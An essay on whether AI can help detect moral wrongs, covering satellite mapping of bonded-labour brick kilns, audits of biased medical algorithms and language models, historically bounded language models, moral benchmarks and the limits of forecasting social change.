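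A map makes those visits easier to plan. A hundred teams, each inspecting one Indian kiln every working day, could visit all 42,982 in about 21 months, or somewhat longer because most kilns close during the monsoon. A large country could realistically do this, but its government would need a list of the kilns to plan it.

We can infer more from ships than from kilns because a ship's movements partly reflect how its crew lives. In 2021, Gavin McDonald and colleagues trained a model on fishing vessels that human rights groups and others had already linked to forced labour. The model rated between 14% and 26% of about 16,000 vessels as high risk. A high rating means that a ship behaves like the ships already accused, which is a good reason to inspect it but doesn't prove a crime.

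### Discrimination that its victims cannot see

Kiln workers know what is being done to them, even if they can't tell anyone, but patients whom an algorithm ranks too low usually don't know it, because they never see anyone else's score. Auditing large numbers of decisions can therefore find a harm that no victim would have reported.

In the best-known example, a 2019 study, Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues examined a commercial program that gave patients risk scores, which American hospitals used to choose who got extra help with complex illnesses. The researchers compared about 6,000 black patients with 43,500 white patients at one large hospital and found that black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, black patients had 26% more chronic conditions.

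The program did not use race. It predicted how much a patient's care would cost and treated that cost as a measure of need, but care for black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for equally sick white patients. Obermeyer's team calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Four researchers, not AI, found this bias using fairly ordinary statistics, because they could compare the patients' scores with their later health. A more powerful system without those records would not have found it.

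Audits have since become much larger, partly because researchers can put the same case to an AI system thousands of times. In 2025 Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a test of nine language models on 1,000 emergency-department cases, half of them real and half invented. Each case had 32 versions that differed only in how they described the patient, for example as black, homeless or rich, and the models gave more than 1.7 million answers in total. The models recommended mental health assessments for some groups of gay and transgender patients about six to seven times as often as doctors thought necessary. They also suggested advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

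Because the medical facts were the same, the descriptions must have caused the differences. Not every difference is discrimination, since being homeless can change what treatment a person needs. The study measured recommendations, not what happened to real patients. The researchers also had to choose which groups to compare. If hospitals mistreat a group that nobody has thought to name, an audit like this will miss it however many answers it collects.

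### Would people accept an AI as the monitor?

Findings about a breach are more useful if people trust the monitor that produced them. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, tested this in five experiments. In the first four, participants read about a company with a financial reason to cut ethical corners. Some read that an AI system checked whether the company followed its ethical rules, and others read that a human executive with the same training did the same job. Participants then rated how willing they were to use the company on a seven-point scale. In the bank experiment, the measure combined this with how appropriate they found the monitor's actions.

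| Company | People analysed | AI monitor | Human monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running shoes | 259 | 4.88 | 4.53 |
| Milk | 203 | 5.14 | 4.64 |
| T-shirts | 193 | 4.86 | 4.48 |
| Bank | 299 | 5.24 | 4.21 |
| Running shoes, no known misconduct | 601, with the next row | 4.85 | 4.53 |
| Running shoes, monitor had put profit first before | 601, with the previous row | 3.49 | 3.19 |

Nyilasy and colleagues think people preferred the AI because they suspected it less of hidden motives. In the bank experiment, participants rated the AI's ulterior motives at 3.02 out of 7 and the executive's at 4.36. The last two rows of the table show a test of that explanation. If it were right, telling participants that the monitor had already put profit before ethics should have removed the AI's advantage. But willingness to buy fell by about 1.35 points for both monitors, and the gap between them barely changed.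 The researchers suggest that people's belief in human self-interest was too strong for the experiment to shift, which is possible, but the prediction still failed.

In the fifth experiment, 302 people rated whether an AI or a named man would produce more ethical results at a clothing company, on a scale from 0 (the man) to 100 (the AI). When the company had already adopted clear rules and the monitor only had to apply them, the average was 46.9, too close to 50 to show a preference either way. When the monitor had to work out what the rules should be, the average was 34.5, a clear preference for the man. So people seem to prefer an AI to an executive whose pay depends on profit, but not necessarily to every human monitor. They were less willing to trust the AI to judge what the rules should be, which it would have to do to find moral errors.

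The participants were mostly online panel members and Australian students, and the companies were imaginary. Their belief that an AI has no motives is also no evidence about the motives of the people who install it. The company still decides which suppliers the system checks and what happens to its warnings, and Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that staff might manipulate an AI for their own ends.

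### What happened after exposure

In May 2026, Indian officials freed 518 people, more than 200 of them children, from kilns in the Nizamabad district of Telangana. Some families had been trapped for up to 25 years. According to The News Minute's *Over 200 children among 518 rescued from bonded labour in Nizamabad*, the investigation began when a labourer, Thupakula Babu, escaped and asked a legal aid authority for help. Police arrested three men.

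Three months earlier, 34 people were freed from a kiln in Karnataka, according to The News Minute's *Threats, abuse, starvation* (2026). A local charity had heard about them through its contacts. Its director found it very difficult even to register a police complaint, and alleged that people with political links came to the station to press her team to drop it. The owner fled with the workers' identity cards, and police had arrested nobody when the article appeared. The families received 30,000 rupees per person and an escort home. Local labourers had told them which state they were in, so at least some people nearby knew they were there.

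An escape led to one of these rescues, and a charity's contacts led to the other. OECD OPSI also credits satellite data with helping charities free people, so the maps may have freed some people sooner. Measuring how much sooner would require comparing places that had the maps with similar places that didn't, which nobody seems to have done.

Detection also doesn't determine what officials do next. In July 2026 India's National Human Rights Commission heard 86 cases of alleged bonded labour at kilns in Haryana. IANS's *NHRC hears 86 cases of alleged bonded labour in Haryana brick kilns* (2026) reports the commission's chairman as saying that in most of them officials had not examined the records properly, and so had no credible evidence for declaring the workers bonded. Victims need that declaration. The Week's *India’s hidden slaves* (2026) describes survivors who struggle to get release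 certificates and the support that should follow, and tells the story of Santosh Rishidev, a 16-year-old who lost an arm in a fodder-cutting machine while he was a bonded labourer on a dairy farm.

Part of the trouble is that some people near the kilns don't see bondage as wrongdoing. *Bonded labour and donkey ownership in the brick kilns of India* cites a widespread presumption that bonded labour and caste-based work are natural parts of the industry. India outlawed bonded labour in 1976, but local custom can still accept it. Kiln operators also have a financial motive, since forced labour is cheap. They also ignore rules that are much easier to check. Laroiya (2026), in *Over 70% Delhi-NCR brick kilns use coal despite CAQM ban*, reports a survey by the Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian research group, that found most kilns around Delhi still burned coal after the authorities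 had banned it.

Stronger penalties change behaviour, though not always in the way regulators want. Brazil publishes a "Dirty List" of employers whom its inspectors have caught using forced labour, and many slaughterhouses have promised not to buy from them. Mittelberg, Skidmore and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering and evasion in response to antislavery policies in Brazil’s cattle sector*, examined millions of cattle sales. Ranchers on the list stopped selling to those slaughterhouses, but they sold more cattle to other ranchers, who then sold them on to the same slaughterhouses.

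Sales records revealed the evasion, which is also a point in favour of better detection. Slaughterhouses could extend their checks to the ranches that supply their suppliers. That would close one route for evasion, but some ranchers would probably look for another.

Obermeyer's audit led to a quicker response. The program's maker repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mix of health and cost, and this reduced the excess illness among black patients at a given score by 84%. The change was fairly cheap for the company, and one supplier could make it for many hospitals at once. By contrast, a kiln owner who frees his workers loses the labour he depends on, and there are tens of thousands of owners to persuade or punish.

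### Factory farming, where the facts are already public

Forced labour persists although almost everyone in public life condemns it. People disagree about whether factory farming is wrong at all, and a shortage of facts isn't the main reason. Ruth Harrison described the new intensive farms to British readers in *Animal Machines* in 1964. The next year, a government committee recommended that farm animals should at least have room to turn round, lie down and stretch their limbs. A European law ended Britain's use of barren cages for laying hens in 2012, 47 years after that recommendation. People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year worldwide, most of them chickens and many from intensive farms.

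Critics argue that these animals feel pain and fear, that close confinement stops them from doing almost everything they are motivated to do, and that cheaper meat is too small a benefit to justify confining them. Some defenders think animals matter much less than people, or that farmers owe animals decent handling but not a natural life. Others stress that cheap protein is important to poor families, and that indoor farming protects animals from predators and bad weather. Many defenders accept that cruelty happens on farms but want better husbandry and stricter inspection, not an end to the system.

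In a 2015 Gallup poll, 32% of Americans thought animals should have the same rights as people, and 62% thought animals deserved some protection but that people could still use them. Nearly everyone polled accepted that animals matter morally, and the disagreement was mostly about how much. Polls may exaggerate support for change, because people can favour protection in a survey and still buy the cheapest chicken.

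Evidence has led to change faster when it showed that existing rules were being broken. In January 2008 the Humane Society of the United States released undercover footage of workers at a Californian slaughterhouse dragging and shocking cows that were too weak to stand. Rules already restricted the slaughter of such cows for food. Within three weeks the company had recalled 143 million pounds of beef, and prosecutors charged workers with cruelty. Footage of pigs in legal crates has also led to change, but mostly through years of campaigning, company pledges and votes such as California's in 2018 to ban the sale of pork from tightly confined sows.

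AI could make the quicker kind of enforcement more common. Cameras and microphones can help farmers and inspectors detect lame animals, coughing pigs and overcrowded sheds, and a government could require farms to use them. Some of the wider dispute is also factual. Good evidence of how caged hens suffer might persuade someone who thinks hens barely notice their cages. But another person may accept all of that evidence and still think the suffering matters less than affordable eggs, and more monitoring would not give him a reason to change his view.

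## Can AI recognise a wrong that its own society accepts?

A camera in a hen house can record injuries, but the moral error lies in the norm that permits the cage, and someone has to judge that norm wrong when most people accept it. Companies train language models in a way that makes this judgement hard to get from them. They first train a model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, so it absorbs the attitudes common there. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of its answers and the company adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they preferred. The writers and raters belong to the society whose norms the model would have to question. A language model built in Virginia in 1750, for example, would have learned from books that slaveholding planters paid for, and planters would have rated its answers.

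### The consensus dilemma

Changing an AI system's values may not help. In *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, Kenward and Sinclair (2021) argue that systems that use some representation of human values to make decisions or give advice will slow moral progress if engineers give them the values most people hold now, and that more progressive values bring problems of their own.

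The first half of the argument starts from trust. People prefer machines whose moral judgements match their own, so companies that want customers will build machines that reflect prevailing opinion. People also like to hand over hard decisions, and they stop questioning a system once it seems reliable, as some pilots do with an autopilot. People who take moral advice from a machine are then less open to reformers. Written rules also tend to outlive their purpose. Kenward and Sinclair cite English employment law, which still carries rules made for "master" and "servant". Finally, a machine's approval could ease the conscience of people who don't live up to their professed values. A shopper who cares about the climate might feel she had done enough because an app called her purchase green.

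If engineers choose more progressive values, they have to pick one set out of many, and their choice reflects the outlook of a small, unelected group. Users may also reject the AI's advice. People tend to discount outsiders' opinions and belittle those who seem to claim moral superiority, and they could easily see a machine as both an outsider and a moraliser.

Kenward and Sinclair admit that they had little direct evidence, since few machines made moral decisions in 2021 and the two knew of no research on whether people resent moral advice from a machine. One of their examples, the 2020 British protest against an algorithm that set school exam grades, is weak support because the students were angry about their grades and had received no moral advice. The experiments on company monitors fit the argument better, since people were less willing to trust an AI once it had to work out what the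 rules should be.

They also agree that AI can support decisions without computing moral values, for example by supplying facts about the environment. Such a system could collect evidence and arguments and leave the verdict to people. This would ease the dilemma but not remove it, because somebody still has to decide which evidence and arguments are worth showing.

### Models that have never read about the present

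The most direct way to test whether a model can recognise a wrong that its own society accepts would be to train one on the writing of a past society with practices that people now see as wrong. Ordinary models are useless for this because their training data covers abolition, and telling them to pretend that the year is 1750 doesn't reliably remove the influence of that data. Researchers have therefore begun to build historically bounded models, trained only on texts written before a chosen date.

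| Model | Language and period | Training text | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | English, before 1930 | 260 billion tokens | 13 billion |
| TypewriterLM | English, 1700–1913 | 54 billion tokens | 7.24 billion |
| Wieszcz-XIX | Polish, 1800–1918 | 6.7 billion tokens | 47 to 349 million |

A token is a word or part of a word, and parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The builders start with scans of old print, which software turns into text with many mistakes. Talkie's makers deliberately used older recognition software because modern AI can insert present-day facts when a page is hard to read. Talkie's text includes books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM, described in *A Language Model from 1913*, and took nearly 98% of its text from books in Harvard's library, most of them from the nineteenth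 century.

A model trained only on old books continues any text it is given, so its makers must also teach it to answer questions. Most teams use a modern model to write or grade the example answers, which can bring back the modern attitudes they had kept out of the training text. Luo and colleagues allowed only answers made from the words of a passage printed before the cutoff, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this".

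Some later knowledge gets into these models anyway. Talkie correctly named the American president of 1936. TypewriterLM had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Luo and colleagues traced the leak to a periodical that the library had catalogued under the year its first volume appeared. They tested the model on hundreds of events after 1913 and found knowledge of well under 1% of them. But they warn that leaked values are harder to catch than leaked facts, because someone has to draw out particular answers and judge them. This is a serious problem for any moral test, because a model that condemned segregation might have derived the objection from older principles or absorbed it from a misdated volume from the 1960s.

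### What the old text teaches

The bounded models pick up the prejudices of their periods. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, warns that his Polish models reproduce them, including antisemitic statements, and Luo and colleagues say that theirs may also produce offensive content. Both warn users without reporting how often this happens. Such output is what one would expect from a system that learns by imitating text.

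A model that repeats a prejudice may still be able to produce the case against it. The novelist Eliza Orzeszkowa published an attack on Polish antisemitism in 1882, and a model trained on writing from both sides can argue for either. Its opinion, if it has one, depends heavily on how the conversation starts.

Old print also leaves people out. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, a historian who tried the vintage model Talkie before its release describes asking 70 copies about themselves. The answers overwhelmingly described men, often Londoners, with occupations such as physician, journalist and gentleman. Men like these got into print. Elizabeth Anderson thinks that resistance by the wronged taught the powerful what argument had failed to teach them, but most of the people who resisted slavery published nothing.

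### The Time Machine experiment

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) have already used Talkie in an experiment about morality, reported in *Time Machine Experiments*. They recruited 240 people in Britain and the United States. Half talked to Talkie and half to GPT-5.5, a current model. In a game, participants also guessed how their model would complete sentences about contested conduct. One sentence concerned a married woman who takes a paid job when her husband can already support the household. Participants had to guess whether the model would call this good, bad or neither, and why.

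Beforehand, both groups thought that people a hundred years ago cared more about being kind, honest, nice and good than people do today. Other researchers have found this belief in many surveys and call it the illusion of moral decline. After about twenty minutes with Talkie, the average rating of people a century ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, so the group no longer rated them above people today. In the GPT-5.5 group it fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. Neither group changed its rating of people today.

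The experiment measured what people today think of the past. Nobody asked Talkie what was wrong with the society of 1930, and Yakura and colleagues say that talking to such a model doesn't establish what people of the period believed. If anything, the result suggests that Talkie voiced period norms that the players disliked. The players may also have rated a whole generation as less kind because they objected to its views on working wives, even though those views are a separate matter from kindness.

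The result bears on Kenward and Sinclair's claim that machines would be restricted to the weakest methods of persuasion, such as offering sensible reasons. A short game with a machine changed these people's minds about history, at least until they filled in the second questionnaire a few minutes later. Changing a norm that they live by might be much harder.

### ProgressGym and the idea of projecting values forward

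An earlier project, *ProgressGym* (2024), tried to teach AI the pattern of moral change. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues gathered texts written between 1221 and 2022. For each of nine centuries, they further trained two versions of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, on that century's texts. The resulting 18 models stood in for the people of their centuries. The researchers scored each model's values on 19 scales, using moral dilemmas and questionnaires about matters such as keeping promises and respect for authority.

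An AI system then moved through the centuries one at a time and learned from the stand-in for each. There were three tasks:

- **Following:** the system scored well if its values stayed close to those of the current century.
- **Predicting:** it scored well if its values were close to those of later centuries.
- **Co-evolving:** its answers also changed the stand-in, and it scored well if the stand-in moved towards the values of later centuries.

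Qiu and colleagues compared systems that learned from the latest century with systems that projected the trend in people's preferences forward and learned from the projection.

| Task | Best score without projection | Best score with projection |
|---|---|---|
| Following | 7.03 | 6.95 |
| Predicting | 31.68 | 31.33 |
| Co-evolving | 38.65 | 38.96 |

The gaps are only about 1%. Projection helped substantially with one training method on the prediction task, but in two of the co-evolving runs it damaged the system so badly that it could no longer follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive, and concede that their stand-ins had limited success in reflecting how values had changed. That isn't surprising, since Llama 3 was trained on modern internet text before it was trained on medieval texts.

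A bigger problem is that the scoring treats closeness to later values as progress. Qiu and colleagues wanted to avoid building in their own view of which way morality should go, but this rule assumes that later values are better. A system that had followed white Southern opinion from 1800 to 1835 and projected it forward would have correctly predicted a bolder defence of slavery. To find moral errors, a system must be able to recognise when a trend is going the wrong way.

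Since 2025 several teams have trained bounded models from scratch, which avoids the problem with Llama 3. The main tests of TypewriterLM and Wieszcz-XIX cover events, vocabulary and general ability. According to Yakura and colleagues, bounded models are interesting partly for whether they can anticipate social changes that came after their cutoff. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a scientific version of this test, which is to see whether a model that had read nothing after 1911 could discover general relativity. Researchers should test moral discovery in the same way.

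### Present models and present disputes

Researchers can also test current models on practices that most people accept and some condemn, though without knowing who will turn out to be right. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, did this for the treatment of animals. They gave 17 models 1,003 statements, such as a customer's praise for a soft pigskin jacket, and asked whether each was speciesist, meaning that it discriminated against a being because of its species, and whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models called 86% of the statements speciesist and 34% wrong.

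The answers followed Western custom closely. The models condemned 49% of the statements about fur, 38% of those about hunting, 30% of those about leather and 28% of those about meat. In a separate writing task, they often wrote justifications for harming farmed animals but refused to write them for other animals. People who oppose factory farming will see these figures as evidence of a blind spot, while those who think it is fine to eat animals will say the models got most of the answers right. The benchmark can't be used to settle that disagreement. But a model whose moral judgments follow those of its culture is unlikely to notice when the culture is wrong.

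More capable models did no better. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4 condemned 30%, 19% and 21% of the statements, respectively. Companies may have trained the later versions to lecture users less, a pressure that Kenward and Sinclair described. All 17 models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones may answer differently.

On a standard questionnaire, the models expressed slightly less speciesism than people do, but when they had to choose which boat's passengers to save, they saved one human over several animals more often than people did. When a description gave the human and the animal equal mental capacities, the models showed no preference for the human. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models weigh mental capacity more than species. If so, the models apply a principle that many philosophers defend but most people don't follow.

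Another test looks for omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing, which favours leaving things as they are. Cheung and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models showed this bias more strongly than people, but they used only 13 pairs of scenarios. Lee, Song and colleagues repeated the test with 218 pairs and eight models in *OMIT the Action* (2026).

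In one pair of questions, a friend can kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version he is waiting to be told to do it, and the question is whether to tell him. In the second he is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop him. Someone who thinks the deer should die will answer yes and then no, and someone who wants it to live will answer the reverse. A person who answers no both times prefers not to interfere, whatever happens to the deer.

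All eight models answered no to both versions of some pairs, at rates from 6% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for its small open model Gemma 3 12B. Larger models did this less than smaller ones from the same family. The rate for Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, was 49% with 8 billion parameters and 11% with 70 billion. But Gemini 2.0 Flash also answered yes to both versions 23% of the time, so it contradicted itself more often than the larger Llama did. Lee and colleagues chose pairs on which AI personas of different ethical theories disagreed. The bias toward no averaged about 30% on those pairs, compared with 17% on a random sample of all their scenarios. None of the eight was a leading model in 2026, and the trend with size suggests that the best current models may do better.

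Omission bias matters here because reform always means interfering with something. A model that favours whatever is already happening would have advised Parliament in 1788 to leave the slave trade alone. A traditionalist may argue that long-standing customs deserve some deference, but that is no reason to favour the friend's plan to shoot the deer merely because he has already picked up the rifle.

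### Applying old principles to neglected cases

The best argument that AI could recognise such a wrong is that reformers rarely need new values. The Germantown Quakers, for example, applied to slaves the rules their readers already accepted. A model could do similar work by applying the principles common in its training text to cases the text passes over, and reporting where the verdicts conflict. This would take broad, thorough checking more than moral originality.

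Some of the evidence above supports this. The models that condemned so few statements about animals still identified most of them as speciesist, so they had the concept even when they didn't act on it. Their answers also make it easy to list tensions in ordinary opinion, such as the gap between fur and meat. Lee and colleagues found that omission bias fell when a prompt encouraged the models to consider moral principles before answering yes or no. A model's first answer may therefore be worse than the best one it can give. However, some of that improvement came with more cases where the models answered yes to both versions, so the prompts partly replaced one bias with another.

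*Meta-ethics and AI* is more sceptical. It defines moral reflection as examining one's own moral framework and revising it when inconsistencies turn up, which it says excludes systems that only change their outputs after feedback. On this view, current models can't reason morally because they predict the next word and can't derive the principles they ought to follow. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own rule that what matters is what a system can do, not what goes on inside it. By that rule, whether models can reason morally is an empirical question. In any case, a model can help detect a moral error without convictions of its own if it gives reasons that other people can check, such as a contradiction that a reader can confirm.

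A contradiction between two moral views doesn't show which one is mistaken. A woman who realises that condemning fur conflicts with eating bacon can give up bacon or stop minding fur. Southern US politicians faced a similar choice in the 1830s and resolved it by embracing slavery. A model that is good at finding contradictions would give people a list of places to look for mistakes, possibly a very long one.

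### The experiment nobody seems to have run

A direct test would ask a model trained only on texts published by 1750, when nearly everyone in power accepted slavery, to argue for and against it. The model would not have seen the Germantown petition against slavery, since nobody published it until 1844, but its training data would probably include Benjamin Lay's printed attack of 1738 on slaveholding Quakers.

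Arguing both sides is only the start. A good advocate can make a case for anything on request, and whoever asks for a speech against slavery has already supplied the suspicion. The test would have to show whether the model itself finds the case for slavery weaker. It could go like this:

1. Ask, without mentioning slavery, which accepted practices are hardest to justify by the principles that most writers of the time profess.
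2. Ask for the best case on each side of slavery, many times and in different words.
3. Ask for a verdict in two settings. Virginia allowed slavery in 1750, while Georgia's founders had banned it in 1735 and the ban was about to lapse.
4. Do the same for practices that still seem sound today, such as enforcing contracts and making parents support their children.
5. Search the training text for the source of each argument.

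| Step | What would count for AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | Slavery comes up near the top, however the question is worded | Slavery is missing, or appears only after hints |
| Both sides | The case for slavery depends on claims that the model's own reading contradicts | Both cases come out equally strong, or the case for slavery wins |
| Virginia and Georgia | The model would end slavery in Virginia and keep it out of Georgia | It would leave both colonies' laws as they are |
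| Sound practices | It defends most of them | It attacks them as readily as slavery |
| Source of the arguments | It combines facts and principles that no single text had combined | It repeats Lay |

If the model only repeated Lay, it would not have detected anything, but it might still be useful. It would have found a disowned book and shown its argument to people who had never heard of it. Critics of slavery lacked that kind of help for decades after 1688.

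Modern judges might score the case against slavery higher because they already think slavery was wrong. They could instead check each argument against a fixed list of questions, such as whether its premises appear in writing from the period. A failure by the model would also be hard to interpret unless it could argue competently about something else, such as tariffs or a standing army.

The main practical obstacle is competence. The largest early collection in ProgressGym's data has about 60,000 printed works, most from before 1700, averaging 116,000 characters each. That is perhaps 1.7 billion tokens. At Talkie's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the collection would support a model of some 90 million parameters, about a quarter the size of Kocur's largest. In tests by Luo and colleagues, a Victorian model of 340 million parameters correctly recalled one historical event out of 492. The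 90-million-parameter model would argue far less well than a pamphleteer. Later print, repeated passes over the same text and works in Latin, Spanish and Portuguese would help, but probably not enough.

Even much larger bounded models write poorly. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 866 questions drawn from texts of 1831 to 1930, such as how an Indian historian of the 1920s would have described the origins of Western education in his country. Models trained only on old text did best when scored on the probability they gave the genuine answer. Commercial systems did better when the models had to write their own answers, though none was fully persuasive. For now, the models that can argue well also know what happened later.

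A smaller trial is possible today. In 1930 English law still punished sex between men, and few people in public life objected. Bentham's essay against such laws was still unpublished, so it shouldn't be in Talkie's training data, although some of that data, such as the work of the English psychologist Havelock Ellis, was sympathetic to homosexual people. Researchers could take Talkie through the same five steps, with this law in place of slavery. They would know what Parliament decided in 1967 and could compare the model's reasons with Bentham's. They would also have to rule out leaked modern opinions, and even then a success would be a single case, which they had chosen because they already knew the answer.

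## Can the long-run consequences of a changed norm be predicted?

In 1959 the English judge Patrick Devlin responded to a committee that wanted to decriminalise sex between men. He argued that societies fall apart when they stop upholding a common morality, and that the law may therefore enforce it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that Devlin had no evidence that societies fall apart in this way. Their disagreement was partly about a forecast, and Parliament changed the law in 1967 without settling whether the forecast was right.

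If an AI system flagged a norm as mistaken, people might agree that the norm does harm and still not know what its replacement would do. The reply to the traditionalists is that the harm avoided by earlier reform outweighs the added risk of mistaken reform, but nobody can judge that without some idea of what a reform will lead to.

### Data, reactions and discoveries

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the facts a planner needs never exist in one place. Each person knows a little about their own circumstances, and much of that is never written down. To predict the effects of banning child labour, a government would have to know how thousands of families would manage without the wages, and many parents wouldn't know until it happened. Hayek later defended tradition on similar grounds. AI can gather more of this information by reading school registers, wage records and interviews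 in many languages, but it can't read what nobody has recorded, including decisions people haven't yet had to make.

People also react to forecasts and to rules. In 1936 the sociologist Robert K. Merton listed reasons why deliberate action has results that nobody intended, among them ignorance, error and wanting the immediate result too badly to think about later ones. Econlib's *Unintended Consequences* describes the last item on his list, the self-defeating prediction, and gives the example of warnings that population growth would cause mass starvation, which helped spur the agricultural research that made starvation less likely. A prediction can also cause what it predicts, as when depositors hear that a bank will fail and withdraw their money, which makes it fail.

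A forecaster can sometimes allow for people's reactions to the forecast. Suppose 80% of drivers would use a new bridge if nobody published a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast deters 0.6% of drivers, who fear a traffic jam. A forecast of 80% would be wrong, because only 32% would then cross. A forecast of 50% would be right, because 80 minus 30 is 50. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a correct public forecast often exists even when people react to it. But the forecaster has to know how people will react, and a new norm can change what people want as well as what they do. Parents who send their daughters to school only because the law requires it may come to think that girls belong there.

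In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, however good the data. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and that nobody can predict scientifically what people will only discover later. For example, someone forecasting in 1920 how marriage would change if more women took paid work could not have accounted for the contraceptive pill, which went on sale in 1960.

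Popper did accept conditional social predictions, such as what a shortage will do to a price. A forecaster can also guess that some discovery will come without knowing what it will be, as a doctor in 1920 might have expected better contraceptives. That helps a little, but if AI speeds up research, as its developers hope, forecasts that depend on the state of knowledge will go out of date sooner, and better data won't fix that.

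### Cluelessness

The philosopher James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that people have almost no idea of the total consequences of their actions. He imagined a bandit in southern Germany, about a century before Christ, who spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and she turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Even small acts can change who meets whom and when children are conceived, and each new person goes on to alter other lives. A changed norm alters the behavior of millions of people at once, and within a few generations most people alive will be people who would not otherwise have existed.

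Lenman was criticizing consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its results. He thought people should stop treating the total of an act's consequences, which nobody can know, as what makes the act right. Other philosophers have replied that effects fade over time, like ripples in a pond, but this is hard to believe about effects on which people come to exist.

Hilary Greaves gave a better reply in *Cluelessness* (2016). The bandit had no more reason to think that sparing the woman would produce a tyrant than that it would prevent one. When unknown possibilities balance like this, they cancel out, and a person can decide based on the effects they can foresee. Greaves called this simple cluelessness and thought it harmless.

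She worried more about complex cluelessness, which arises when there are real reasons to expect both good and bad long-run effects and nobody knows how to weigh them. Bed nets that protect children from malaria save lives now, and they may also change the size of later populations, which could be good or bad for the people in them.

Some invented numbers show why this is difficult. Suppose a reform will certainly do 100 units of good soon, and in the long run will do either a million units of good or a million units of harm. If the chance of the good outcome is 50%, the long-run effects cancel and the reform's expected value is 100. At 51% it is 20,100, and at 49% it is minus 19,900. Someone whose evidence fits anything between 49% and 51% can't say whether to support the reform. To be sure that they should, they would have to know that the chance was at least 49.995%, and no person or machine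 can justify a probability that precisely.

The economist Tyler Cowen has offered a partial answer, arguing that uncertainty about the far future is a weak reason to give up a very large benefit now. His argument helps in a case like the abolition of the slave trade, but in the arithmetic above it works only if the immediate benefit is large compared with the suspected long-run imbalance.

Cluelessness about long-run consequences also applies to keeping a norm. A parliament that kept slavery in 1800 would have affected who existed in 1900 as surely as one that abolished it. A traditionalist therefore needs a particular reason to expect harm from a change, beyond the fact that its consequences are unknowable. Most disputes about norms concern the next few decades, and there is some evidence about how well forecasters can predict over that period.

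### How well experts have forecast social change

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports two forecasting tournaments for social scientists. Each team received several years of monthly American data on up to 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for each main party, and bias about race and about women's careers. In May 2020, 86 teams predicted the next 12 months. Six months later, 120 teams took part in the second tournament, in which earlier teams could revise their forecasts and new teams could join.

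The organisers compared the forecasts with those of three mechanical methods: the historical average, a random walk (in which the next value is the last one plus a random change) and a straight line through past data. In the first tournament, the social scientists clearly beat all three on only one measure out of 12, openly expressed bias about gender and careers. In the second they did so on five, all about racial or gender bias. On polarisation, their errors in the second tournament were about twice those of the straight line. Overall, they did no better than 802 members of the public who had seen the same data, although they were ahead on four measures. Teams did better when they had published on the subject, kept their models simple and relied on past data.

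The first year of the pandemic was a hard time to test forecasters. The teams were also predicting how attitudes would drift over 12 months, whereas a reformer wants to know what a deliberate change will do. Predicting that may be easier in one way, since the change is known, but there may be no past data on a norm that nobody has tried.

Longer forecasts are rarer because someone has to ask precise questions and then wait. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored predictions that specialists and other well-educated people made in 1988 and 1997. The forecasters estimated the chance that particular countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons, or that their borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years.

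The table gives the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25.

| Subject | Specialists | Others | Share of cases that changed within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 12% |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | 23% |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation clearly beat the other forecasters, as well as a rule that applied the true average rate of change. When they gave a country a better than even chance of acquiring the bomb, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. Errors grew with time on both subjects, but two and a half times as fast for borders.

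The study had only four proliferation specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance of being right, and attributed part of the forecasters' success to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". The specialists also thought nuclear war less likely than the other forecasters did, so they would have lost their lead on that question if a nuclear war had broken out.

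A nuclear weapons programme takes years, needs rare equipment and depends on a few governments, whereas secession depends on many people watching one another and deciding whether the time is right. Moral change is more like secession, so it is probably harder to predict than the result for nuclear weapons suggests.

### What AI forecasters could do by 2026

In February 2026 Metaculus (2026), which runs public forecasting tournaments, reported that its professional forecasters still outperformed AI, and projected that AI would pass them by the middle of 2027. AI improved faster than that on at least one test. According to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its continually updated set of questions.

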